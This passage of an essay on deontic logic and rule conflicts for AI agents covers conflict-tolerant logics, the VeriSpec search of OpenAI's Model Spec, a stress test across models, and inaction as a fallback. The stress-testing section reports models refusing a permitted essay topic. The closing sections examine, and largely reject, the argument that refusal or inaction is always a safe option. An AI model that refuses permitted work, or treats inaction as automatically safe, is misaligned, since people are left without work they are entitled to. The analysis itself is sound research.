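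*Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (Robaldo and Pozzato, 2024) takes three requirements for a good conflict-tolerant logic from a survey by the logician Lou Goble. The logic must treat conflicts as consistent, not explode, and account for the Smith argument and some more elaborate variants of it.

Standard deontic logic derives Smith's duty to perform national service in two steps. Agglomeration combines the premises into "Smith ought to (fight or serve) and not fight", and inheritance then yields the conclusion. Since unrestricted agglomeration contributes to explosion, an obvious compromise is to combine two obligations only if the agent could fulfil both. This restriction preserves the Smith argument, because his two obligations are compatible, but blocks the step from O*a* and O¬*a* to O(*a* ∧ ¬*a*).

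The compromise explodes too. Suppose the robot again has the obligations O*a* and O¬*a*. By inheritance, O*a* gives O(*a* ∨ *x*), "the robot ought to treat A or discharge every patient", just as the obligation to mail the letter gave an obligation to mail or burn it. Since "*a* or *x*" and "not *a*" are compatible, the robot may combine them, and it concludes that it ought to discharge every patient. This has the same form as the Smith argument. A logic will therefore explode if it allows conflicts, allows the Smith argument for every pair of obligations, and always allows the step from O*a* to O(*a* ∨ *x*).

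Some repairs give up the Smith argument, some block the step to O(*a* ∨ *x*), and some record which disjunctions the rules contain and which the robot only derived.

### Giving up agglomeration

Williams rejected agglomeration, partly because evaluative words other than "ought" also fail to agglomerate. For example, it may be prudent to accept one job and prudent to accept another, but very imprudent to accept both.

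On this view the robot ought to treat A and ought to treat B, but it is false that it ought to treat both. The agglomeration proof fails at line 4, and the explosion fails at its second step. The inheritance proof still works. If the logic keeps inheritance, the robot can still derive O¬*a* from O*b*, so the logic must also drop deontic consistency. Inheritance also lets the robot derive O(*a* ∨ *b*), that it ought to treat one patient or the other.

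A logic without agglomeration cannot combine the two premises of the Smith argument, so the conclusion no longer follows. Many simpler inferences are lost too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontic logic gives the example of someone who has promised one friend to meet Jones and another friend not to. This person also ought to visit Tom and, if they visit Tom, to hand over a letter from Jane. Tom and the letter have nothing to do with Jones, yet without agglomeration it no longer follows that they ought to hand over the letter. A robot using this logic could be given the rules that it must bring a patient lunch and that, if it brings lunch, it must bring the patient's tablets, and still never conclude that it must bring the tablets.

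Bas van Fraassen proposed a more selective account in 1973. Each possible outcome gets a score, which is the set of imperatives in force that it fulfils. A proposition A ought to be the case if some outcome in which A is true fulfils a set of imperatives that no outcome in which A is false fulfils in full. The ward example has two imperatives, and the scores are as follows.

| What the robot does | Imperatives fulfilled |
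|---|---|
| Gives the dose to A | Treat A |
| Gives the dose to B | Treat B |
| Splits the dose | None |
| Does nothing, or waits for the doctor | None |

O*a* is true, because giving the dose to A fulfils "treat A" and no outcome in which A goes without the full dose fulfils it. O*b* is true for the same reason. O(*a* ∧ *b*) is false, because no outcome contains both. O(*a* ∨ *b*) is true, because either treatment fulfils an imperative and the outcomes in the last two rows fulfil none. There is no obligation to discharge every patient, because the robot could get any score it gets while discharging them without doing so.

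Van Fraassen's account also correctly implies that Smith ought to serve, because serving without fighting fulfils both of Smith's imperatives and no outcome without service does. This result depends on "fight or serve" being one of the imperatives. The account also implies that "treat A or discharge every patient" ought to be true, but nobody commanded it, so it adds nothing to any score and cannot combine with "do not treat A" to imply that every patient ought to be discharged.

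In the Smith argument, the third ought-statement therefore no longer follows from the first two alone. One also has to know which imperatives the statements are based on. This is a loss for a logician who wants general laws about "ought", but it matters little to a designer, who already has the list of rules.

Van der Torre and Tan reached a similar result in 2000 by fixing the order of the steps. In their two-phase logic, the reasoner must finish combining obligations before deriving weaker ones from them. Robaldo and Pozzato repeat Goble's complaint that this order works but has no evident rationale. Van Fraassen's imperatives suggest the rationale that only what someone actually commanded should be combined.

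A score records only whether an outcome fulfils an imperative, and this weakness matters more on the ward. Splitting the dose and doing nothing both get an empty score, although splitting gives both patients some chance of living.

### Horty's two default logics

Horty showed in 1994 that van Fraassen's account can be expressed in default logic, which Raymond Reiter had devised in 1980 for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. A default rule allows a conclusion unless it contradicts something else the reasoner accepts. The standard example is Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and a Republican. By default, Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not. Applying either rule blocks the other, so there are two coherent sets of conclusions, which Reiter called extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't.

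The ward has the same shape. One default is to treat A, the other is to treat B, and the background facts include that there is only one dose. In one extension the robot treats A and not B, and in the other it treats B and not A. Horty gives two ways of reading obligations off these extensions:

- An act is obligatory if *some* extension contains it. The robot then has both O*a* and O*b*, but not O(*a* ∧ *b*), because no extension contains both.
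- An act is obligatory if *every* extension contains it. Neither O*a* nor O*b* survives, and what is left is O(*a* ∨ *b*).

On either reading, Smith ought to serve, because Smith's two defaults are compatible and produce a single extension. Neither reading leads to explosion. In his review of Horty's 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults*, Thomason finds both readings viable. He also thinks Horty convincingly shows that the arguments against moral conflict fail, even for obligations that take everything into account.

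The second reading gives the same result as the disjunctive requirement that opponents of dilemmas favour, and neither counts B's death as a violation. The first reading preserves B's claim, which matters if the hospital wants the robot to recognise contrary-to-duty obligations, those that come into force when an agent breaks another obligation. But it also gives the robot two incompatible answers about what it ought to do.

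Thomason raises a difficulty for both of Horty's methods. An agent has to turn its obligations into a specific plan, but what two good plans have in common may not be a plan. For example, a robot arm cannot carry out the instruction "Give the dose to A or to B." Picking one extension arbitrarily does produce a plan, but Thomason thinks there should be room for a reasoned choice between extensions, which neither method provides.

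Horty's defaults can also be ranked by priority, so they are well suited to representing a rule hierarchy. If the disconnection rule outranked the treatment rule in the machine case, the only extension would be the one in which A stays on the machine. With both rules in the top tier, there are again two extensions.

### Restricting inheritance

Goble developed the alternative, which keeps agglomeration and weakens inheritance. In one family of systems, which Goble calls DPM, an obligation passes to its consequences only if the obligatory act is also permitted. This stops the explosion because nothing follows from O*a*, including O(*a* ∨ *x*), when *a* is both obligatory and forbidden. The Smith argument is valid with the added premise that Smith may serve without fighting, which nobody would dispute.

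The added premises are harder to establish on the ward. To derive O(*a* ∨ *b*) from O*a*, the robot needs the premise that treating A is permitted. To derive it from O*b*, it needs the premise that treating B is permitted. The strict treatment rule permits neither, because treating either patient leaves the other without the full dose. So in a prohibition dilemma the robot cannot derive even that it ought to treat one of the two. It still has O*a* and O*b* separately, and doing nothing breaks both, but the logic yields no single obligation that expresses this.

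Goble's other well-known system, BDL, meets all three requirements. According to Robaldo and Pozzato, only BDL and a slight variant do so among the twelve logics in Goble's survey that revise the standard axioms. BDL takes the Smith argument as an axiom, so if "*p* or *q*" is obligatory and *q* is forbidden, *p* is obligatory. It also keeps agglomeration and the rule that whoever ought to do two things together ought to do each. To avoid explosion, it must then block the step from O*p* to O(*p* ∨ *q*).

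Deleting inheritance is not enough to do that, because *p* is logically equivalent to *p* ∧ (*p* ∨ *q*). If the robot could replace a statement inside the O operator with any equivalent one, it could go from O*p* to O(*p* ∧ (*p* ∨ *q*)) and then derive O(*p* ∨ *q*). BDL therefore allows the replacement only under a stricter notion of equivalence. As a result, two wordings of a rule that are equivalent in ordinary logic can have different consequences, which is awkward when several people edit the rulebook.

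BDL has another problem in the antidote case. Since it keeps agglomeration, O*a* and O*b* give O(*a* ∧ *b*), so the robot ought to give both patients a full dose when it has only one. This is consistent in BDL, which drops "ought implies can", but it is a poor instruction for a planner.

### Changing the logic underneath

Explosion also depends on the principle of ordinary logic that a contradiction implies everything. Paraconsistent logics reject this principle but keep both agglomeration and inheritance. Their models include "impossible" worlds in which a statement and its negation are both true, so the robot can have O(*a* ∧ ¬*a*) without having to discharge anyone.

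The principle that a contradiction implies everything follows from two simpler rules. One goes from *p* to "*p* or *q*". The other, called disjunctive syllogism, goes from "*p* or *q*" and "not *p*" to *q*. A paraconsistent logic has to drop one of them, and most drop disjunctive syllogism. But the Smith argument relies on that rule, so Smith's duty to serve becomes hard to derive. Dropping the other rule preserves the Smith argument, but the robot can then no longer go from "treat A" to "treat A or B". Either way, the robot's two intelligible obligations, one to each patient, become a single self-contradictory one. Most people who believe in dilemmas would not describe Sophie's predicament that way.

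Adaptive logics sacrifice fewer inferences by letting a program use all of standard deontic logic except where it has found a conflict. Such a logic has a weak base that tolerates conflicts, a list of abnormalities (here, every statement of the form O*p* ∧ O¬*p*), and a strategy for withholding the stronger inferences from any obligation involved in an abnormality. The person with conflicting promises about Jones can now conclude that they ought to hand over the letter, since nothing conflicts with visiting Tom. On the ward, the robot would reason cautiously about the antidote and normally about lunches and tablets. A sensible person behaves in much the same way. Of the repairs that work on ought-statements alone, this one seems best suited to a robot with many duties and an occasional conflict.

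Its conclusions are provisional, though. The two premises imply that Smith ought to perform national service. If an equal authority then orders Smith to fight, that order conflicts with "Smith ought not to fight", and the program may have to withdraw a conclusion that Smith has already acted on. Anyone auditing the robot therefore needs to know what it had derived at each moment, as well as its rules.

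*Two Adaptive Logics of Norm-Propositions*, by Beirlaen and Straßer, presents logics that consistently represent both conflicts and gaps. This is useful for the antidote case, which involves one of each.

Most of these logics were built for obligations that directly contradict each other, such as meeting Jones and not meeting Jones. The antidote conflict is contingent because it exists only when there is one dose. The designer has to give the robot that fact and a way to infer from it that treating B means not treating A. Otherwise the robot will hold both O*a* and O*b* without detecting a conflict.

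### Conflicting norms in software

Little of this work has been implemented in software. Robaldo and Pozzato knew of no implementation of any logic in Goble's survey when they built their own system. It runs on RDF and SPARQL, the standards for storing and querying linked data on the web, and its rules for obligation mostly follow BDL. The system omits the rule from *p* to "*p* or *q*" because a program that applied it freely would keep adding new statements to its database until it crashed.

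One program distinguishes conflicts between obligations from contradictions. In standard deontic logic, "it is obligatory to leave the building" and "it is obligatory not to leave the building" contradict each other. But if there were a fire inside and a sandstorm outside, both obligations might hold, and people would have to break one of them. The program marks such a pair as a conflict and keeps running.

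It also accounts for physical constraints. In one example, John must pay £3 at a parking meter that accepts only cash, but a new law prohibits paying in cash. He will break one of these norms whatever he does, and Robaldo and Pozzato conclude that he should not be punished for it. The single dose on the ward is a constraint of the same kind. The intended users are legislators, who would learn of the conflict and amend the law, so the program does not need to choose which norm to break.

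Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, want the program to choose between conflicting norms. They list three tie-breaking rules that are common in software for interacting agents: prefer the more specific norm, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. Their calculus combines default logic with inheritance, and they prove that when someone first requires and then prohibits the same act, the later statement takes precedence wherever the two overlap. If your sister said last week not to help her cook and now asks you to help, you should help.

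They also argue that a norm's specificity doesn't decide whether it prevails. "You must cook on Monday" and "you cannot cook vegetables in the morning" don't conflict, because you can cook something else. When a specific norm does make an exception to a general one, the specific norm prevails because it came later.

None of the three tie-breakers suits the antidote case. Both demands come from one rule, so they have the same authority and are equally specific. Only recency would break the tie. The calculus compares norms about the same act, so a programmer would have to enter B's claim as a prohibition on treating A. If B's claim arrived a minute after A's, the robot would conclude that it must not treat A. Preferring the later norm is a reasonable way to follow a person who changes their mind, which is what Olson and colleagues designed it for, but a new patient's need does not cancel an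 earlier patient's.

In the *Handbook*, Sven Ove Hansson imagines a country whose legal code lets employers hire and fire as they please. Its parliament then adds a right not to suffer discrimination but leaves the older rule in place. Courts settle conflicts between the two case by case, perhaps sometimes in favour of one and sometimes the other. A designer can copy this by storing a robot's rules unchanged and resolving conflicts only when the robot has to act. Overriding a rule in one emergency then does not change it for later patients.

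### What the logics settle

Williams's, van Fraassen's and both of Horty's accounts yield O(*a* ∨ *b*) in the antidote case. This rules out both doing nothing and waiting for the doctor, since neither treats anyone in time. It also rules out splitting the dose, but only because *a* and *b* stand for giving a *full* dose. If the designer had written "the robot gives A some of the antidote" and the same for B, splitting would fulfil both obligations and there would be no conflict to resolve. The wording therefore determines whether the robot may gamble on saving both patients, and the designer chooses it before applying any logic.

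The logics sometimes allow inaction. In the machine case, the robot ought not to disconnect A and ought to treat B, which it can do only by disconnecting A. The corresponding disjunction is "leave A connected or treat B", and a robot that does nothing satisfies it. The disjunction excludes only disconnecting A and then failing to treat B.

No deontic logic can settle which patient should get the antidote from these premises alone, which are O*a*, O*b* and the fact that the robot cannot do both. Swapping *a* and *b* throughout gives the same three premises in a different order, so the same swap would turn any proof that the robot should treat A rather than B into an equally good proof that it should treat B rather than A. The formulas don't include the difference between a 10 percent and a 40 percent chance of death after treatment. For that difference to affect the result, a hospital has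 to add a premise that ranks the two treatments. Horty's ordered defaults would then produce a single extension, in which the robot treats A.

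## Finding and avoiding top-tier conflicts before the agent acts

Logic alone cannot tell the robot which patient to treat, so the hospital would do better to find the conflict before the robot faces it with ten minutes to decide. Checking that the rules are consistent in the usual sense is far too weak a test, because rules can easily pass it and still conflict in practice.

### Consistent rules that still collide

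Under Ruth Marcus's test, rules are consistent if people can obey all of them in some possible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of criminal defence lawyers, who must keep their clients' disclosures confidential but must also be candid with the court, which includes reporting a client's perjury. These duties pass the test because there is a possible world in which clients never commit perjury. But some real clients do, and their lawyers then cannot fulfil both duties, even though the rules are consistent.

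Marcus's test is a poor design check because a designer can satisfy it by choosing any possible world in which nobody breaks the rules. *Quandaries and the Logic of Rules* (Hamblin, 1972) describes a parking lot where one sign tells drivers to leave their keys in the dash and another tells them to remove the ignition key. Nobody who parks there can obey both signs, but they pass the test because nobody disobeys them in a world where nobody parks there.

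A stricter test covers every situation that could really arise. The top tier fails if any of them is a prohibition dilemma, in which every available option breaks some top-tier rule. Hamblin calls this a quandary and counts doing nothing as an option, so in a quandary doing nothing also breaks a top-tier rule.

The result of the check depends largely on which situations count as feasible. If the designer of the ward robot never considers a case with two poisoned patients and only one dose, the treatment rule will pass.

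Hamblin also distinguishes four degrees to which a set of rules can be free of quandaries, from the most demanding to the least:

| Kind of freedom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Absolute | No circumstances leave anyone without a permitted act |
| Legislative | No quandary arises as long as everyone obeys the rules |
| Strategic | Each person has a way of acting that keeps them out of quandaries, whatever others do |
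| Minimal | It is possible for everyone to act so that no quandary arises |

The treatment rule has minimal freedom, which is close to Marcus's consistency. It lacks legislative freedom, because two people can swallow poison on the same afternoon without anyone breaking a rule. Most board and card games have legislative freedom at best. A bridge player who plays two cards on one trick will have none left for the last trick, but only because of the earlier breach. Legislative freedom is enough for bridge, where the other players can blame the culprit and deal again, but a ward robot has to act even when the conflict is someone else's fault.

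### Searching a long rule text

Applying the stricter test to a long document by hand is slow. In October 2026 Xie and colleagues presented VeriSpec, the program that produced the count of 405 rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. It searches a specification for conflicts, using a language model to read it. The researchers chose not to translate the rules into a formal language first, because translation tends to lose the differences between "may", "should" and "must".

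The program first splits the text into separate rules. The version of August 18, 2026 already had 279 labels, most of them marking particular principles, and a coding agent added 126 more. Each rule has an authority level, a precondition (when it applies) and a postcondition (what the model must then do), both written in ordinary English. The program also attaches any examples, exceptions or advice on trade-offs from elsewhere in the document, because these often resolve apparent conflicts.

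Comparing every rule with every other would take more than 80,000 checks, nearly all of them between unrelated rules. VeriSpec therefore groups rules by topic, such as output format or when to refuse, and only within one authority level, since rank already settles conflicts between levels. This produced 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules, including 14 groups at root level.

A language model, Claude Opus 5, then examines each group five times. To report a conflict, it has to describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply. Xie and colleagues call this situation a witness. The model also has to explain why no response could satisfy both rules there and why nothing in the attached context resolves the conflict. Two people review each report.

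Requiring evidence cut the number of conflicts the model reported in the same groups from 221 to 13, while the number the reviewers confirmed rose from 3 to 5. Xie and colleagues also tried giving a model the whole document and asking for conflicts. An agent reported 9 and a single prompt produced 16, but all were wrong, often because the model had overlooked a nearby exception. The full method cost $55.62, about $11 per confirmed conflict, so a designer can afford to repeat it after every revision.

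Of the five confirmed conflicts, four are at user level and one is at system level, the second highest of the Model Spec's five levels. No root-level candidate survived review, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the 190 root rules are free of conflicts. VeriSpec compares two rules only if they fall into the same group, and nobody knows how many conflicts it misses. The number of candidates reached 13 only on the fifth and last pass, so a sixth might have found more. The Model Spec also tells models to default to inaction when root-level rules conflict. A reviewer could take this as settling a clash even if inaction breaks a rule too.

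### The legal-omissions case

The system-level conflict is the closest to a top-tier conflict. One rule requires the model to operate within applicable legal constraints, including local law where the deployment is local. Another requires it to tell the user openly about any content it has omitted for legal reasons. The two rules conflict when a user asks a question whose full answer includes information that a local law requires the model to leave out, and the law also forbids the model to acknowledge the omission.

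| Response | Legal rule | Transparency rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the full answer | Breaks it | Keeps it |
| Leaves the information out and says so | Breaks it | Keeps it |
| Leaves the information out silently | Keeps it | Breaks it |

Refusing to answer at all probably doesn't help, because the model would then be omitting everything for legal reasons and would still have to acknowledge or conceal that.

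Adding "unless the law forbids it" to the transparency rule would remove the conflict, but users under such a law, who most need the rule, would never learn that anything was missing. Ranking transparency above the law would make the model break the law. OpenAI, unlike the model, can choose not to offer a local deployment in a place with such a law. Finding the conflict early is valuable partly because the people who deploy an agent often have more options than the agent will have later.

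In at least one of the five conflicts, the model can act without breaking either rule. A user describes conduct that puts their child at risk and asks the model to say they are not a bad mother. As Xie and colleagues describe it, one rule permits polite reassurance and another forbids it as flattery. Hamblin points out that permissions cannot create a quandary, because nobody breaks a permission by not using it. A pass might allow its holder to go anywhere in the precincts and, further down, bar them from the security areas. The pass is inconsistent, but the holder can comply by staying out of those areas. The model can likewise comply by withholding the reassurance. OpenAI may want to clarify the text, but the model does not need a fallback policy for this case.

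### Conflicts that a pairwise check misses

VeriSpec's definition of a conflict requires two distinct rules. It would cover the machine case, where the treatment rule conflicts with the disconnection rule, but it excludes the antidote case, where the treatment rule conflicts with itself. It also excludes cases where three rules can't all be followed together but any two of them can.

Suppose the ward robot's top tier has three more rules: answer patients' questions about their own care, never tell a patient anything false, and never disclose one patient's treatment to another. The robot has given the dose to A, and B asks whether the patient in the next bed got it instead.

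| The robot's reply | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|
| Yes | Confidentiality |
| No | Honesty |
| Declines to answer | Answering questions |

Each reply keeps two of the three rules and breaks the third. A program that checked this situation two rules at a time would find no conflict, because for every pair there is a reply that satisfies both.

Checking triples as well would take much more work. The 190 root rules of the Model Spec form 17,955 pairs but 1,125,180 triples, and some conflicts may need four rules or more. The number of rules needed never exceeds the number of options, though, because the designer can pick one broken rule for each option, and those rules already conflict. A conflict over four options, for example, needs at most four rules.

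When the options are few, it is easier to start from the situation than from the rules. Following Hamblin's definition, a designer can cross out every act that any rule forbids and see whether any acts remain. This catches conflicts among any number of rules, including a single rule that conflicts with itself. If the rules are in a formal language, a solver can do this, as it can for test dilemmas. For rules in prose, a designer could change the verifier's instructions so that it checks whether any response satisfies the whole group of rules, not just each pair. People would still have to review its answers.

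Checking one agent at a time can also miss conflicts between agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases in which two people have different duties and either can fulfill theirs, but not both. If the robot must treat A, a nurse must treat B, and both are relying on the ward's only dose, neither has conflicting duties, but only one can succeed. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases are a problem for moral theory, since no single agent chooses both acts. But a hospital can decide both, at least when it writes the rules and buys the supplies, so it should check the rules of everyone who uses the same supplies against each other.

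### Disagreement between models as a clue

Conflicts in a specification may also show up in how models behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They sampled 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. In other versions of each request, the user leaned towards one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which the researchers selected a varied set of about 300,000.

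Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the scenarios. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000.

Zhang and colleagues checked the five OpenAI models' responses against the Model Spec to see whether disagreement points to faults in the rules. Three language models judged each response, and it failed if most of them rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row below covers 1,000 scenarios.

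| Scenarios | At least one model fails | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Within the last group, the rate at which all five failed rose from 0.7 percent where disagreement was lowest to 9.7 percent where it was highest. If the rules were clear, at least one of a wide variety of responses should comply, so when none does, the rules may be unclear. In one such scenario, helping the user risked breaking the safety rules, but refusing broke a rule to assume good intentions.

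This is still only indirect evidence of a conflict, because five responses can all fail even when a sixth, which no model gave, would have satisfied every rule. Xie and colleagues add that models may disagree because of their training or abilities, regardless of the text, and that outsiders don't know which version of the Model Spec a given model was trained on.

Rules can also conflict when models agree. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think the refusals follow the rules on factual accuracy but break others, including one that no topic is off limits. Whether these rules really conflict is debatable, but searching only for disagreement between models would have missed the case.

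The judges are another weak point. Any two of them agreed on only 68 to 77 percent of responses, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, was also among the models being tested. The measured failure rate depends heavily on who interprets the rules, and it rises from 9.7 percent to 49.4 percent if a single judge's objection is enough to fail a response.

A designer can use both methods. Disagreement between models reveals situations that nobody on the design team imagined, and the designer can then check the text of the rules to see whether they allow any response in those situations.

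### Arranging for conflicts to be rare

Some conflicts come more from circumstances than from how the rules are worded. Rewording the treatment rule, for example, won't give the hospital a second dose of antidote. Marcus argued, in Greenspan's summary, that a moral code that allows dilemmas can still guide action as long as it includes a second-order principle, meaning one about how to live with the other rules, that people should avoid situations where those rules conflict. People can follow this principle by arranging their lives so that conflicts are rare, and the hospital can follow it mostly by buying more antidote.

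Suppose that on average one patient needs the antidote in every ten resupply periods, and that cases arise independently. The ward will run short in about 1 period in 210 if it stocks one dose, and in about 1 in 6,500 if it stocks two. The second dose helps much less if poisonings come in clusters, as when a family shares a meal.

Other conflicts come from the agent's own commitments, such as incompatible promises. Hamblin offers two repairs. The first changes the rule "keep your promises" to "keep any promise that is compatible with earlier ones". This makes quandaries practically impossible, but it leaves the person who received the later, conflicting promise with no claim. The second keeps the original rule and adds another that forbids making a promise that conflicts with an earlier one. Both promises then remain binding, and the agent is at fault for having made the later promise. The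 added rule suits a hospital that wants to hear about failures, because the robot's log will show when it overcommitted itself.

It is less clear how much an agent should give up to avoid conflicts. Hamblin imagines a soldier who promises to meet his girlfriend at six and is then recalled to his unit by five. A court-martial might tell him that he had no right to make the promise because he knew he could be recalled. By that reasoning, a soldier could hardly ever promise to meet anyone. Hamblin denies that people must always avoid acts that could lead to a quandary, since the risk may be small and worth taking. A designer who adopts Marcus's principle therefore has to decide how likely a conflict must be before the robot gives up something useful to avoid it.

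A badly written duty to avoid conflicts could also lead to both patients' deaths. The treatment rule covers only treatments that the robot holds, so the robot could avoid any conflict over the antidote by never picking it up. This option gives the treatment rule what Hamblin calls strategic freedom from quandaries, at least for the antidote, but using it defeats the rule's purpose. The robot also needs a rule requiring it to collect the treatments its patients may need, and the duty to avoid conflicts must not override that rule.

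### Checking a detour against a commitment

An agent can avoid some conflicts while it works by checking how a new task would affect its existing tasks. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) tested such a check in 1,000 simulated search-and-rescue scenarios. In each, a vehicle moves around a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones. A user assigns it one victim to rescue. It can carry two victims at a time and may pick up others along the way, but it loses any victim it hasn't reached within 45 time units. The vehicle can enter a hazard zone, but doing so breaks a rule.

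Two of the five agents in the experiment differ in how they treat the assignment. Both keep out of hazard zones and consider a detour to any victim within five cells if it improves a score based on rescues, deaths and time. The "utilitarian-deontic" agent then makes the detour, while the "dutiful" agent does so only if it could still reach the assigned victim before the deadline.

In the paper's illustration, the user assigns a victim called John, and the vehicle passes near another called Sheila. The utilitarian-deontic agent goes to Sheila and arrives too late for John. The dutiful agent foresees this, goes to John first and then picks up a third victim, Max.

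The researchers ran every scenario twice, once with a time penalty for crossing hazards and once without. The two agents performed as follows without the penalty.

| Agent | Assigned victim rescued | Average number of victims rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian-deontic | 50.7% | 1.361 |
| Dutiful | 81.1% | 1.540 |

With the penalty, the dutiful agent rescued the assigned victim in 81.2 percent of scenarios. A "deontic" agent, which avoided hazards and never made detours for other victims, rescued the assigned victim in 81.3 percent. The dutiful agent's extra rescues therefore barely reduced how often it rescued the assigned victim.

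The dutiful agent also rescued more victims than the utilitarian-deontic agent, so honouring the commitment did not mean saving fewer people. The check may not be the only reason, because the dutiful agent was also limited to one extra rescue per mission. The utilitarian-deontic agent had no such limit, and the researchers did not test the limit separately.

This kind of check stops a detour from creating a conflict, but it cannot remove a conflict that already exists. The dutiful agent failed in roughly 19 percent of scenarios. A rescue was possible in all of these, though perhaps only through a hazard zone, because an agent that ignored the hazard rule and headed straight for the assigned victim succeeded in every scenario when hazards added no time. If the hazard rule and the duty to the assigned victim had both been in the top tier, some of these scenarios would have been dilemmas from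 the start.

On the ward, the robot could run a similar check before it accepts an errand. If a trip to the laundry would take twelve minutes and a patient may need a dose within ten, the robot should decline the trip. The same check would go wrong if applied to the antidote. Suppose A arrives a minute before B. The robot would treat A's dose as a commitment and B's as an optional task, so A would get the dose because A arrived first. That may or may not be fair, but the hospital should openly decide how to choose between patients rather than leave the choice to a scheduling check. The designer can prevent this by applying the check only to optional tasks and counting every patient's treatment as a commitment from the moment they arrive.

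## Doing nothing as the fallback

Conflict checks and spare doses make top-tier conflicts rarer, but the ward robot will still meet some and needs a fallback policy for them. The simplest is to do nothing. An attractive argument for this policy is that an agent whose rules only forbid things can apparently keep them all by not acting. If that were right, the robot would never face a top-tier dilemma.

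### An argument that one option is always clean

The argument generalises Rajczi's point that murder, torture and mutilation are all things that people do. It rests on three assumptions:

- Every top-tier rule forbids acts of some kind, and no top-tier rule requires an act.
- The agent can always do nothing.
- Doing nothing is never an act of a forbidden kind.

Doing nothing, written *n*, is an option in every situation. Top-tier rules only forbid certain kinds of act, and *n* is never one of them, so *r*(*n*) = 0 for every top-tier rule *r*. Prohibition dilemmas therefore can't arise, because they need every option to break some top-tier rule. Obligation dilemmas can't arise either, because they need at least two required acts and top-tier rules require none.

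The conclusion follows from the assumptions, and it would be very useful because a designer could add prohibitions without checking them against each other. But every duty to help has to move to a lower tier, where under lexical priority it cannot justify even the slightest breach of a prohibition. If confidentiality were in the top tier, for example, the robot could not reveal one private fact about A to save B's life.

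The argument also fails to justify inaction as a fallback. If its assumptions hold, the agent never needs a fallback. If one of them fails and the agent is in a real dilemma, every option, including doing nothing, breaks a top-ranked rule. Anyone who still prefers inaction needs another reason to think it is the least bad violation.

### Where the assumptions fail

A moving vehicle has no neutral option. A car at 65 miles an hour covers 29 metres a second. If its software stops sending commands, the car will hold its course, coast or brake, depending on how the engineers built it, and any of these may kill someone. Hard braking stops the car in about four seconds and 60 metres, but a truck behind it may need more distance to stop.

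Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track, where five people are working, to another, where one person is. Foot thought this driver faces two conflicting duties not to kill. A driver who lets go of the controls still kills five people. The German commission on automated driving asked that a vehicle in an emergency put itself into a "safe condition". That is sensible, but someone has to design the manoeuvre of pulling over and stopping, and it may not be available in time.

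Doing nothing can also break a rule when the agent has already started a process. Suppose the ward robot has set up a painkiller drip and then learns that the dose will stop the patient's breathing within twenty minutes. If the robot does nothing, its own earlier act kills the patient, which breaks the rule against killing. If another top-tier rule forbids it to end any treatment without a doctor's order, and no doctor can come in time, stopping the drip breaks that rule. The two rules conflict even though both are prohibitions.

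A designer could make the argument work by counting only new commands as acts. The robot would then break no rule by letting the drip run, and the car would break none by rolling into a crowd with its steering unchanged. Counting acts this way would keep the rules from ever conflicting, but it would also permit the deaths the rules are meant to prevent.

Some rules also forbid allowing harm. The treatment rule does, and so does the First Law of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. An agent that has set nothing in motion can always avoid injuring anyone by doing nothing, but it can't always prevent harm that way. Doctors, lifeguards and parents all have duties to prevent harm, and a robot that takes over some of their work will probably need them too.

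Even silence may not be neutral, because it can disclose a secret, depending on what the robot says on other occasions. In the earlier example, B asks whether the patient in the next bed got the antidote, and the robot can decline to answer. But if it truthfully says "no" whenever the answer is no, and declines only when the answer is yes, B can work out the answer from the refusal. To protect A's confidentiality, the robot also has to decline when it could safely have said no.

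### OpenAI's inaction rule

The Model Spec is the best-known rule hierarchy with inaction as its fallback. In the February 12, 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wrote that when two principles at the highest level, "platform", conflict, "the model should default to inaction". By the October 27 version, OpenAI (2025) had renamed the level "root" but kept the rest of the sentence.

The October version also added a "system" level below root, for rules that OpenAI may vary by product or by the user's age. In February, OpenAI's own system messages had platform authority, so if one of them conflicted with a platform rule, the conflict was within the top level. From October, the root rule wins, so ranking settles some conflicts that might otherwise have required the inaction rule.

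OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the release includes an updated chain of command, which covers how to resolve conflicts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". Inaction is therefore probably still the default at the root level. A developer who depends on this should still check the sentence in the current text, because even a small change of wording, such as from "inaction" to "the safest option", would make a large difference to an agent.

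The rule makes most sense given that OpenAI describes root rules as "mostly prohibitive". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says OpenAI keeps such rules few because it expects AI to become something like basic internet infrastructure, and wants to limit intellectual freedom only where nearly all users and developers need the limit. If every root rule were a prohibition, a model that only writes text could nearly always keep them all by declining.

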